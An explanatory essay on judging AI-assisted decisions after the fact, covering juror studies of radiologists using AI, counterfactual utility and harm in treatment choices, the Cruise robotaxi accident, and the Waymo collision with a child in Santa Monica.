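AI can also change how people judge the human who uses it. In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly three-quarters of the jurors sided with the patient when an AI system had found the bleed, compared with just over 56% when AI wasn't mentioned and 50% when the AI had missed it too. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site.

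The patient was harmed in every version, so the study cannot measure outcome bias, but it does show the effect of comparing a radiologist with an AI. Jurors usually have to imagine whether a more careful radiologist would have found the bleed, and the AI's correct result looks like an answer. It is only a partial answer, because software may detect things a careful radiologist would miss, especially if it also flags many healthy scans.

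Jurors can still fairly consider an AI warning when judging the radiologist's decision if the radiologist knew about it at the time. In one version, jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. A flagged scan would still have a 50% chance of showing a real bleed, which is a good reason to look harder. Jurors would be biased only if they also held it against the radiologist that this particular warning turned out to be correct.

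Giving jurors error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when jurors learned that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared contained a bleed. The jurors seem to have recognised that the radiologist had agreed with a system that was very rarely wrong when it cleared a scan.

Jurors also respond to how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up in which 282 people judged a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion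 in both cases, so the jurors were giving credit for a more careful process. Reading the scan first also leaves a record, normally missing, of what the radiologist would have concluded without AI.

Fear of lawsuits can still distort decisions. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the study, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too severe. Patients then undergo more follow-up tests, and health care costs more.

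In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found a similar pressure in a treatment decision. They analysed answers from 2,808 American and German laypeople and German physicians about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

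In two of these versions, the doctor gave the same standard dose and the patient suffered the same harm, but the AI's recommendation differed. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, American laypeople rated the doctor 5.45 when the AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 when it had recommended another. German laypeople showed a similar drop, while the smaller drop among German physicians was not statistically significant. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. The American results repeat those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants in the newer study answered in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to medical AI may have changed since.

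### Errors that AI causes and errors it prevents

Mock jurors judge one case at a time, always after something has gone wrong. A hospital deciding whether to use AI also has to consider the cases in which AI prevents harm, which don't lead to lawsuits. Lehner and Yeo (2025) show in *When is using AI the rational choice?* how this can make a beneficial system unattractive to the organisation that would deploy it.

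Lehner and Yeo compare two diagnoses for each patient: the one a clinician reaches with AI, and the one the same clinician would have reached without it. If the two differ, AI changed the diagnosis, for better or worse. They arrange the possibilities in a "counterfactual outcomes matrix" and illustrate it with cancer screening. They invented all the numbers that follow, so the example shows how the mechanism works but doesn't estimate what happens in real hospitals.

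Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. A clinician working alone would find 145 of these cancers, and with AI the clinician finds 160. The AI helps the clinician find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed, but causes them to miss 10 others. The clinician still misses 40 cancers with AI, including 30 they would have missed anyway. False alarms fall from 180 to 160.

Lehner and Yeo then assign a utility to each result from the medical facility's point of view. Finding a cancer is worth 2, missing one −10, a false alarm −1 and a correct all-clear 1. Multiplying by the probabilities gives the average utility per patient:

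Clinician alone: 0.145 × 2 + 0.055 × (−10) + 0.18 × (−1) + 0.62 × 1 = 0.18

Clinician with AI: 0.16 × 2 + 0.04 × (−10) + 0.16 × (−1) + 0.64 × 1 = 0.40

On these figures, using AI more than doubles the value of the outcomes. But the facility may face further consequences if someone notices that AI changed a diagnosis. Suppose a patient's cancer goes undetected and a clinical review concludes that the clinician would have found it without AI. The reviewers may accuse the clinician of giving up the duty to make the final judgment, and a lawsuit may follow. Lehner and Yeo count this as an extra loss of 30. A cancer found thanks to AI might bring good publicity, which they value at 5.

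These extra gains and losses count only if someone discovers what the AI did. A missed cancer often leads to a review, whereas hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis. Lehner and Yeo therefore assume that 80% of AI-caused misses come to light, but only 1% of AI-caused catches:

| What happened because of AI | Cases per 1,000 patients | Chance that someone notices | Extra utility if noticed | Average effect per patient |
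|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 25 | 1% | 5 | +0.00125 |
| Cancer missed | 10 | 80% | −30 | −0.24 |
| False alarm raised | 70 | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |
| False alarm avoided | 90 | 1% | 5 | +0.0045 |

The effects add up to about −0.25, which reduces the facility's utility from 0.40 to 0.15, below the 0.18 it would get without AI. The facility would therefore be better off avoiding the system, even though patients would do better with it.

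The facility also gets a misleading picture of the AI's effects. The AI leads to two and a half times as many catches as misses, but the facility learns of eight misses per 1,000 patients and, on average, only one catch per 4,000. An administrator who judged the system by the known cases would see 32 failures for each success.

The final comparison depends entirely on the invented inputs, as Lehner and Yeo acknowledge. If 70% of the AI-caused misses came to light instead of 80%, the facility's utility would be 0.182, slightly better than without AI. If catches came to light as often as misses, at 80%, it would be 0.25. In real hospitals, though, misses probably do come to light more often than catches.

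Hindsight bias could make the problem worse. Reviewers who know where the tumour is may feel sure that the clinician would have spotted it without the AI, and so blame the AI for some of the 30 cancers that the clinician would have missed anyway. Lehner and Yeo describe an older case that didn't involve AI, in which a radiologist's defence argued that the cancer was visible on the image only to someone who already knew its location. The patient was awarded over $800,000.

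Changing how clinicians use the system can reduce the extra cost of blame. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the clinician. Stopping it from declaring any scan free of cancer almost eliminated that extra cost. Where the AI and the clinician disagreed most, the restriction preserved 0.066 of the 0.078 improvement in outcomes. However, it gives clinicians more work, and patients lose some of the benefit to protect the facility from blame.

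### The Cruise accident

Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023, Cruise reported that its driverless taxis in San Francisco were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet underneath it and causing critical injuries.

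California withdrew Cruise's licence, and the company took all its taxis off the road. About a year later, General Motors gave up on robotaxis. Lehner and Yeo argue that the accident did not contradict the safety statistics, and that it had such a large effect because a human driver would not have dragged the pedestrian. In their terms, an error caused by AI outweighed a larger number of accidents that AI had prevented but that no one could identify.

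A single accident can reveal a design fault even when it provides little evidence about the overall accident rate. The pedestrian ended up under the Cruise taxi by bad luck, but the software then made the taxi pull over. Criticising that response is not outcome bias, because the response was part of the software's design and other Cruise taxis ran the same software. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision. The fault justified a repair, though it did not by itself show that the taxis were more dangerous than human drivers.

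Cruise's conduct towards regulators also mattered. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not suspend the permits until 24 October, three weeks after the accident, when it said that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. A regulator that relies on a company's own safety figures has good reason to withdraw a permit when it can no longer trust them, however rare the accident was.

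## What does one result say about what would have happened otherwise?

Cruise could compare its taxis' accident rate with that of human drivers, but it could not tell from this whether a human would have avoided any particular accident. Every decision has the same gap between averages and single cases, and statisticians can calculate its size.

Suppose an AI system draws up a treatment plan for each patient with a certain infection, and the clinic's default is a standard plan. Each patient has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result the patient would have with the AI's plan, and Y(0) is the result they would have with the standard plan, where 1 means recovery and 0 means failure. A patient with Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 recovers only if the clinic uses the AI's plan.

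The clinic can follow only one plan per patient, so it sees Y(1) or Y(0) but never both. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, trace potential outcomes to Neyman (1923) and Rubin (1974). They credit Holland (1986) with naming the inability to see both outcomes "the fundamental problem of causal inference".

Now suppose the clinic runs a perfect trial. It randomly assigns a huge number of patients to the two plans, everyone follows the assigned plan, and the clinic records every result. On the AI's plan, 70% of patients recover, compared with 50% on the standard plan.

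A manager can learn from the trial that the AI's plans are better on average, by 20 percentage points. A regulator who wants to know whether they are the best available would need more evidence, because the trial compared only two options. The family of a patient who failed to recover may ask whether the AI's plan caused the failure, but even a perfect trial can give only a range for the probability that it did.

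### The range that a perfect trial leaves

Let h be the percentage of patients who recover only with the standard plan. These are the patients whom the AI's plan harms. Since 50% recover with the standard plan, 50 − h must recover with either plan. Since 70% recover with the AI's plan, 70 − (50 − h) = 20 + h must recover only with the AI's plan. That leaves 30 − h who recover with neither. No percentage can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 30, and every value in between fits the trial perfectly:

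| Type of patient | Least possible harm | If the two results are independent | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers with either plan | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Recovers only with the AI's plan | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Recovers only with the standard plan | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Recovers with neither plan | 30% | 15% | 0% |

The AI's plan therefore benefits between 20% and 50% of patients and harms between 0% and 30%. The difference between the two is always 20 points, which is all that the trial measures.

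For the family, the relevant patients are the 30% who fail with the AI's plan. Of these, h would have recovered with the standard plan, so the chance that it would have saved this patient is h/30, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The trial does not narrow this range. It does narrow the range for a success. Among the 70% who recover with the AI's plan, 20 + h would otherwise have failed, so the chance that a patient recovered because of the AI's plan is between 20/70 and 50/70, or 0.29 and 0.71.

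These ranges follow from general formulas that Tian and Pearl (2000) derived in *Probabilities of Causation* by searching every division of cases that fits the data. They showed that the ranges are as narrow as the data allow. More patients would make the 70% and 50% estimates more precise but leave the ranges almost as wide.

Courts have had to settle such questions anyway, and according to Tian and Pearl, they have often held an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubled the risk, because the chance that it caused a given case is then above one half. Suppose a patient's treatment fails under the standard plan, and the patient sues the clinic for not using the AI. The risk of failure was 50% under the standard plan and would have been 30% under the AI's. That is 1.67 times as high, so the claim would fail under the doubling rule. But the chance that the AI's plan would have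 saved this patient is between 40% and 100%, and may well be more than half, so Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative.

### What would narrow the range

The extra assumption that narrows the ranges most is that the AI's plan never harms anyone, which statisticians call monotonicity. Then h is 0 and every range shrinks to a single number. The AI's plan benefits exactly 20% of patients, the probability that a patient who recovered under it did so because of it is 0.29, and a patient who didn't recover under it wouldn't have recovered under the standard plan either. The trial cannot confirm the assumption, since h = 0 and h = 30 produce identical results. Support has to come from knowing how the plans work, for example that the AI's plan only adds a harmless supplement to the standard one.

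*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies AI systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers from which the expert must choose. Such a system can raise average accuracy, but it does harm whenever an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the list. A similar assumption here is that shortening a list never makes an expert miss a correct answer that is still on it. If that holds, the system does harm only when it leaves out an answer that the expert would have found alone, and researchers can count those cases from experts' unaided work. No experiment can check this assumption, because nobody can give the same expert the same case with a longer and a shorter list while keeping everything else unchanged. A weaker assumption, that shorter lists don't lower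 experts' average success when they contain the right answer, is testable, but it gives only a range for the harm.

Information about patients can also help. Suppose half the patients are over 60. Among them, 50% recover with the AI's plan and 60% with the standard one, while among younger patients the figures are 90% and 40%. The averages are still 70% and 50%, but the AI's plan must now harm at least 10% of the older patients, or 5% of everyone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing only part of how causes and effects connect rules out possibilities in a similar way.

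Ordinary clinic records can add information that the trial lacks. If clinicians who are free to choose between the two plans achieve 90% recovery, better than either plan achieves alone, they must be noticing which patients suit which plan. If the AI's plan would cure only 70% of these patients, at least 20% recovered on the standard plan and would have failed on the AI's. The possible share of patients harmed by the AI's plan narrows from 0–30% to 20–30%. For a trial patient who failed on the AI's plan, the chance that the standard plan would have worked rises to at least two in three.

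This reasoning requires that the patients in the records resemble those in the trial. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, doubt that this is usually true. They point to a large arthritis trial with two parts of nearly identical design, where the patients still differed between the parts in important ways at the start.

### Better than what?

Everything so far has compared the AI with the standard plan. Suppose that 30% of patients recover with no treatment, 75% with another company's AI and 80% under the best clinician in the country:

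| Baseline | Recovery with the baseline | The AI's plan, at 70%, is |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30% | 40 points better |
| Standard plan, as the usual clinician applies it | 50% | 20 points better |
| Another AI | 75% | 5 points worse |
| Best clinician | 80% | 10 points worse |

Each of these comparisons is valid for some purpose. A clinic deciding whether to switch the AI on should compare it with the standard plan, which its patients would otherwise get. If the clinic is choosing which AI to buy, it should compare the AI with the rival product. Comparing the AI with the best clinician is useful only if she could treat these patients, or if the clinic wants to know how much room for improvement remains.

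The baseline also determines whom the AI harmed. If a patient didn't recover on the AI's plan and wouldn't have on the standard plan, but would have under the best clinician, the AI left the patient worse off than that clinician would have, but no worse off than the clinic's normal care. An AI that monitors patients and ignores a heart attack does no harm relative to a baseline of doing nothing, because it does nothing. If the baseline is a nurse who would have called for help, the AI may have caused the patient's death.

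Asking whether any available alternative would have worked is a poor way to judge a failed decision, because some alternative nearly always would have. If there were ten other plans, each with an independent 50% chance of saving the patient, the chance that at least one would have worked is 99.9%. A reviewer who picks the baseline after seeing the result can therefore condemn almost any failure, and would do better to choose it beforehand.

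### Measuring harm by the counterfactual

In the 70/50 trial, the AI's plan might harm nobody or harm 30% of patients, and the number of recoveries would be the same either way. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that an AI system should take this difference into account.

Richens and colleagues ask readers to imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients it kills would have lived without treatment, so the second treatment harms 10% of patients and the first harms none. They say that doctors systematically favour the first.

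Their definition compares a person's actual utility with the utility they would have had under a default action. The harm of an action is the expected shortfall:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

The max keeps gains for some people from cancelling losses for others. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. If a recovery counts as 1, the benefit in the trial is 0.20 + h/100, the harm is h/100, and the difference is 0.20 whatever h is. The value of h therefore doesn't affect the choice of an AI that maximises expected utility. To make it matter, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ times the harm, where λ (lambda) is the extra weight given to a harm over an equal benefit, so a harm counts double when λ = 1.

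Penalising harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for a woman called Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that penalises variable returns never chooses that trade, and if the penalty is large enough it cancels her investment, because it treats swings in the market as if it had caused them. An assistant with a large enough penalty for harm makes the trade, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had left her investment alone.

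Richens and colleagues prove that an objective that scores only the situation, the action and the actual result can't prevent needless harm under all conditions. An action is needlessly harmful if an alternative is at least as good on average and does less harm. As long as results matter to the user when comparing the default with two other actions, conditions can change so that following the objective means choosing a needlessly harmful action, even if the AI is retrained under the new conditions. A designer therefore can't avoid counterfactuals just by penalising deaths after the dangerous treatment more heavily.

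For example, suppose the disease changes so that the first treatment now kills a fifth of patients and the second becomes harmless, with survival still at 80% for both. The results look the same as before, so an AI with an extra penalty on deaths after the second treatment keeps choosing the first, even though it is now the dangerous one.

The proof shows that results alone are not enough to calculate harm. The AI also needs a causal model of what would have happened to each patient under the default. The proof doesn't supply that model, and the trial results fit many such models. Checking whether an AI uses a good one is also difficult. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, report a proof that an observer cannot infer from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful the AI believes its own decisions are.

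Richens and colleagues' practical example is the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to pooled results from randomised trials, that predicts how much a given daily dose reduces symptoms. They defined harm as symptoms ending up worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects did not count. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg could cut harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%.

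The 90% figure makes this trade-off look excellent, but it depends on two assumptions about individual patients. The model assumes that each patient's responsiveness carries over from one dose to another, and that all other chance influences on symptoms would have been the same without the drug. Comparing different patients on different doses cannot confirm either assumption. The 2% loss is much more reliable because it concerns only averages.

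### The case for average effects only

Dawid and Senn reject the whole approach as "dangerously misguided". They would use everything known about a patient to choose the treatment with the higher probability of recovery. Among all rules that use the same information, this one produces the most recoveries, so a rule that weighs harm separately must either lead to the same choices or produce fewer recoveries. They also doubt that potential outcomes exist as fixed facts about a patient, since much of what decides a recovery may happen by chance after treatment begins. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise on this point, with a theory of counterfactuals that doesn't assume a deterministic world.

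The two sides can choose differently in the 70/50 trial. Dawid and Senn would use the AI's plan, and 700 of every 1,000 patients would recover. A clinic that counts harm double would score the AI's plan at 70 − h, where h is the percentage of patients who would recover only under the standard plan. It would score the standard plan at 50, since that plan can't do harm relative to itself. If h is below 20, the clinic also chooses the AI's plan. If h is 30, it chooses the standard plan, and only 500 patients recover. That choice spares 300 patients a failure the AI's plan would have caused, but loses 500 recoveries only the AI's plan would have produced.

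The clinic also can't tell from the trial whether h is 0 or 30. If λ is below about 0.67, it doesn't need to know, because the AI's plan is the better choice even in the worst case. Above that, the recommendation depends on h, which the trial can't measure. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that there are several respectable ways to choose without knowing h, such as preparing for the worst or assigning probabilities to its possible values, and that they can lead to different treatments. The clinic couldn't check later whether it had chosen well, because no patient ever learns their own h-type.

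Sarvet and Stensrud say they are promoting neither side, but they warn that when the outcome is death, a rule that weighs counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. They contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which means giving a patient a treatment that does worse on average for patients with the same relevant characteristics. By that definition, the AI's plan in the earlier example harms only the patients over 60. Giving them the standard plan and younger patients the AI's plan avoids this harm and raises overall recovery from 70% to 75%.

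They also found that ordinary clinic records raise the minimum possible harm exactly when those records would also help someone who cares only about average results to choose better. For example, the records of the clinicians who achieved 90% recovery show both that the AI's plan harms at least 20% of patients and that the clinic should let the clinicians choose. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) go further in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, arguing that people on both sides of the debate will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

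Another objection is that weighing harm separately leads to absurd choices. Koch and colleagues discuss an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in which a person must play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. Everyone should choose the seven-chamber gun. But suppose a rule gives one point when choosing the six-chamber gun saves a life that the other gun would have taken, and half a point when choosing the seven-chamber gun does the same. If the two guns' results are independent, the rule favours the six-chamber gun.

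Koch and colleagues reply that the rule is silly for roulette but not incoherent. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the outcomes being ranked include what would have happened as well as what did. This answers the charge of irrationality, but we still don't know what would have happened. Koch and Imai had already shown in 2025 that trial data always suffice to evaluate a counterfactual rule only if it scores each potential outcome separately and adds up the scores. When there are just two options, every such rule ranks them the same way as some ordinary rule that considers only the choice and its actual result.

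Average effects therefore seem the better default for choosing between two AI systems. A hospital may still decide that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but it should then say how much worse, and which unproven assumption about h it is relying on. The family, however, is asking about one patient, and a better average doesn't answer that question.

### When success leaves nothing to see

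Results are even harder to judge when an AI is trying to prevent harm, because a successful intervention looks the same as an unnecessary one. If an AI warns a driver, and the driver brakes and doesn't crash, the warning may have prevented a crash or interrupted a safe journey. If drivers obey every warning, we can't tell from a record of journeys without crashes whether the system is excellent or gives warnings at random.

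Koch and colleagues give an example that uses the odds from the roulette case. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail, which may keep them in jail until trial. With bail, 6 in 7 people (86%) are not rearrested, compared with 5 in 6 (83%) of those released. If a person's results under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who is reluctant to have the state cause harm might reasonably prefer release, even though it leads to slightly more rearrests.

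Without the independence assumption, bail might prevent a rearrest in between 2.4% and 16.7% of cases. So when someone on bail is not rearrested, the chance that bail prevented it is between 3% and 19%. At least four in five of these apparent successes would have happened without bail, and the judge can't tell which ones.

A backup can also hide a real success in this comparison. Suppose an AI blocks a fraudulent payment that the bank's older filter would have blocked a second later. The customer would have lost nothing without the AI, so by this comparison the AI's benefit is zero. But the older filter didn't stop the payment, and without either system the money would have been lost.

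Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by letting the evaluator hold other events fixed as they actually happened. In one of their examples, a thief steals a man's golf clubs moments before a second thief would have. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, the victim is no worse off. But if the evaluator assumes that the second thief still does nothing, the victim would have kept his clubs had the first thief not taken them. The same method credits the AI with stopping the payment in the bank case.

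It is hard to decide when to use this method. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes $1 and thereby stops another from taking $2 with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but they hold the other person's behaviour fixed only in the first, because that matches their moral intuitions. Someone evaluating an AI system can instead choose according to the purpose of the evaluation. A bank deciding whether to keep paying for the AI should assume the older filter would have responded as it normally does, and count no benefit for this payment. An engineer checking whether the AI detects fraud should hold the filter's behaviour fixed, and count the payment as a success.

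## Would a human driver have done better? One collision examined

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed.

The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 am, the taxi dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left at a stop sign and headed north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the taxi, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked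 and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the taxi was probably speeding inside that zone moments before. That may be true, but the taxi had just turned from a stop sign and could have been picking up speed, since going from 15 to 17 mph over 25 feet takes only gentle acceleration.

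The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the agency was investigating whether the taxi showed "appropriate caution" in that setting. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB says it was in a queue at a stop sign. The difference could matter because double-parked cars outside a school are a stronger sign that children are getting out. Both investigations were still open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), and the NTSB's preliminary report does not give a cause.

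Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says that the taxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms that the taxi was traveling at 17 mph before it braked but gives no impact speed, so both the 6 mph and 14 mph figures are Waymo's. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

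### Where the 14 mph comes from

Waymo attributed the figure to its "peer-reviewed model". KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reproduces Waymo's link, which leads to a 2022 page about benchmarking. Waymo's benchmark at that time was NIEON, an unimpaired simulated driver whose eyes are on the conflict, meaning the situation that will end in a crash unless someone acts.

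NIEON's reaction time comes from Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*. They assume that a driver has some expectation about what others will do, such as that the car ahead will keep going. The clock starts at the first visible evidence against that expectation. The ramp-up time is how long the evidence then takes to become clear. They fitted a straight line to 36 real crashes and near-crashes:

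response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger becomes clear within half a second, the driver responds after about 0.87 seconds. This includes moving a foot to the brake and waiting for the brakes to act.

Once NIEON responds, its braking force rises at a steady rate to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain that Waymo simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to pick one without knowing the results. Waymo also gives NIEON a faster response when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. This makes NIEON a demanding benchmark in an emergency. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human drives this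 well all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

The evidence that it reacts as a real person would in Santa Monica is weaker. All 36 events in the reaction-time data involved a driver closing in on a vehicle ahead. Engström and colleagues then checked the formula against average response times from four driving-simulator studies, also of cars braking ahead, and it explained 62% of the variation between them. Its predictions were off by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The 0.1-second error was in the study where the danger developed fastest. That study is the most similar to a child running out, but it still involved a car braking ahead.

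Small errors in timing matter a great deal here. For a car braking at a constant rate:

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × braking rate × braking distance

Suppose the taxi and the imagined human both brake at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 12 feet, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 4.4 feet. The human therefore starts braking 7.6 feet later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph, and that delay could account for the whole difference between Waymo's two figures. If the human reacted 0.1 seconds sooner than the model predicts, the impact would be at 12 mph, and if 0.1 seconds later, at 16 mph. Waymo's post gives a single figure for the human's impact speed, with no margin of error.

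A computer can plausibly react 0.3 seconds faster than a person, so Waymo may well be right that its taxi reacted better than an attentive human would have. But the claim covers only what happened after the girl came into view.

### The 2026 Reference Driver

In June, months after publishing the 14 mph figure, Waymo (2026) announced a more elaborate model, the Reference Driver, which it had developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works.

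The simulated driver judges distance and speed from how large another vehicle appears and how fast it seems to grow, so it can miss small changes far away. It predicts many possible paths for that vehicle, at first favouring those that obey the rules of the road. If its own plan looks likely to end badly, a measure of surprise builds up. When this passes a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans, favouring those that avoid a collision, or at least soften it, and that don't require harsh braking or leaving the lane. In one simulation, a car ahead brakes suddenly. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise to change its plan, and 0.2 to move its foot, so the car begins to slow after 1.4 seconds.

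Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car drifting across the road. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, a car pulling out at a junction. None of the three involved a pedestrian. The model reproduced some human failures as well as successes. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car test, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. In another version, it typically started steering at least half a second later than people did.

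The 2025 preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* discloses that four of the researchers worked for Waymo and that Waymo funded part of the Delft research. These ties are a reason to want outside tests, and Waymo has made the code available to researchers.

According to Waymo, the Reference Driver can also represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. That ability would be useful for judging the Santa Monica collision, but the published tests don't measure it. Each test begins with another vehicle doing something dangerous, and in the braking test the modeled driver's target speed is its starting speed. The model would need data on how careful people drive past a school at drop-off time to estimate how fast such a person would go.

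### A slower start

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to Waymo's comparison on this point. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he argues that a careful, competent human would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop, or would have taken a different route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

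Waymo and Koopman can both be right, because their comparisons start at different moments. Waymo's starts when the girl appears, with a human driver in the taxi's place, presumably at the same 17 mph. Koopman's starts earlier, while the driver is still choosing a speed or a street.

A small change in speed can make a large difference. Waymo's own figures imply that the taxi would have stopped in time had it been travelling at 15 mph. By the braking formula, the distance that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph will stop a car travelling at √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph, whatever the braking rate, as long as it is the same in both cases. A slower taxi would also have covered less ground before its brakes took effect, which adds to the margin.

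The table applies the same method to a human driver. It assumes that the girl comes into view at the same distance whatever the driver's speed, and that the driver brakes at a constant 0.7 g without swerving. Nobody has published that distance, so each column uses a distance that reproduces Waymo's figure of 14 mph for a driver starting at 17 mph.

| Human's starting speed | Impact if braking starts after 0.7 seconds | After 1 second | After 1.5 seconds |
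|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 19 mph | 20 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph (Waymo's comparison) | 14 mph | 14 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 mph | 8 mph | 6 mph |
| 14 mph | 6 mph | 3 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |

In the 15 mph row, longer delays give lower impact speeds because a driver who reacts slowly but still brakes from 17 mph to 14 must have seen the girl from further away. One second is a reasonable middle value for the delay. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) found that drivers typically start braking less than a second after a danger becomes urgent, though again for drivers closing in on a vehicle ahead. With a one-second delay, changing the braking rate to 0.5 g or 0.9 g moves the 15 mph driver's impact speed only to 9 or 7 mph, respectively.

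So an attentive human who had slowed by 4 mph would not have hit the girl, despite reacting later than the taxi. The table may also overstate the danger slower cars posed to her. She was crossing from the taxi's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. A driver who started at 14 mph and braked after a second would have reached her path about 0.3 seconds later than the taxi, and might have missed her.

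An earlier starting point can also favour the car. Billy Riggs, who directs an autonomous-vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. According to the table, an attentive person driving at 20 mph, which was legal at that spot, would have hit the girl at 19 or 20 mph. Waymo's taxi therefore compares well with a typical driver, who goes a little faster, though a careful driver going a little slower would have done better.

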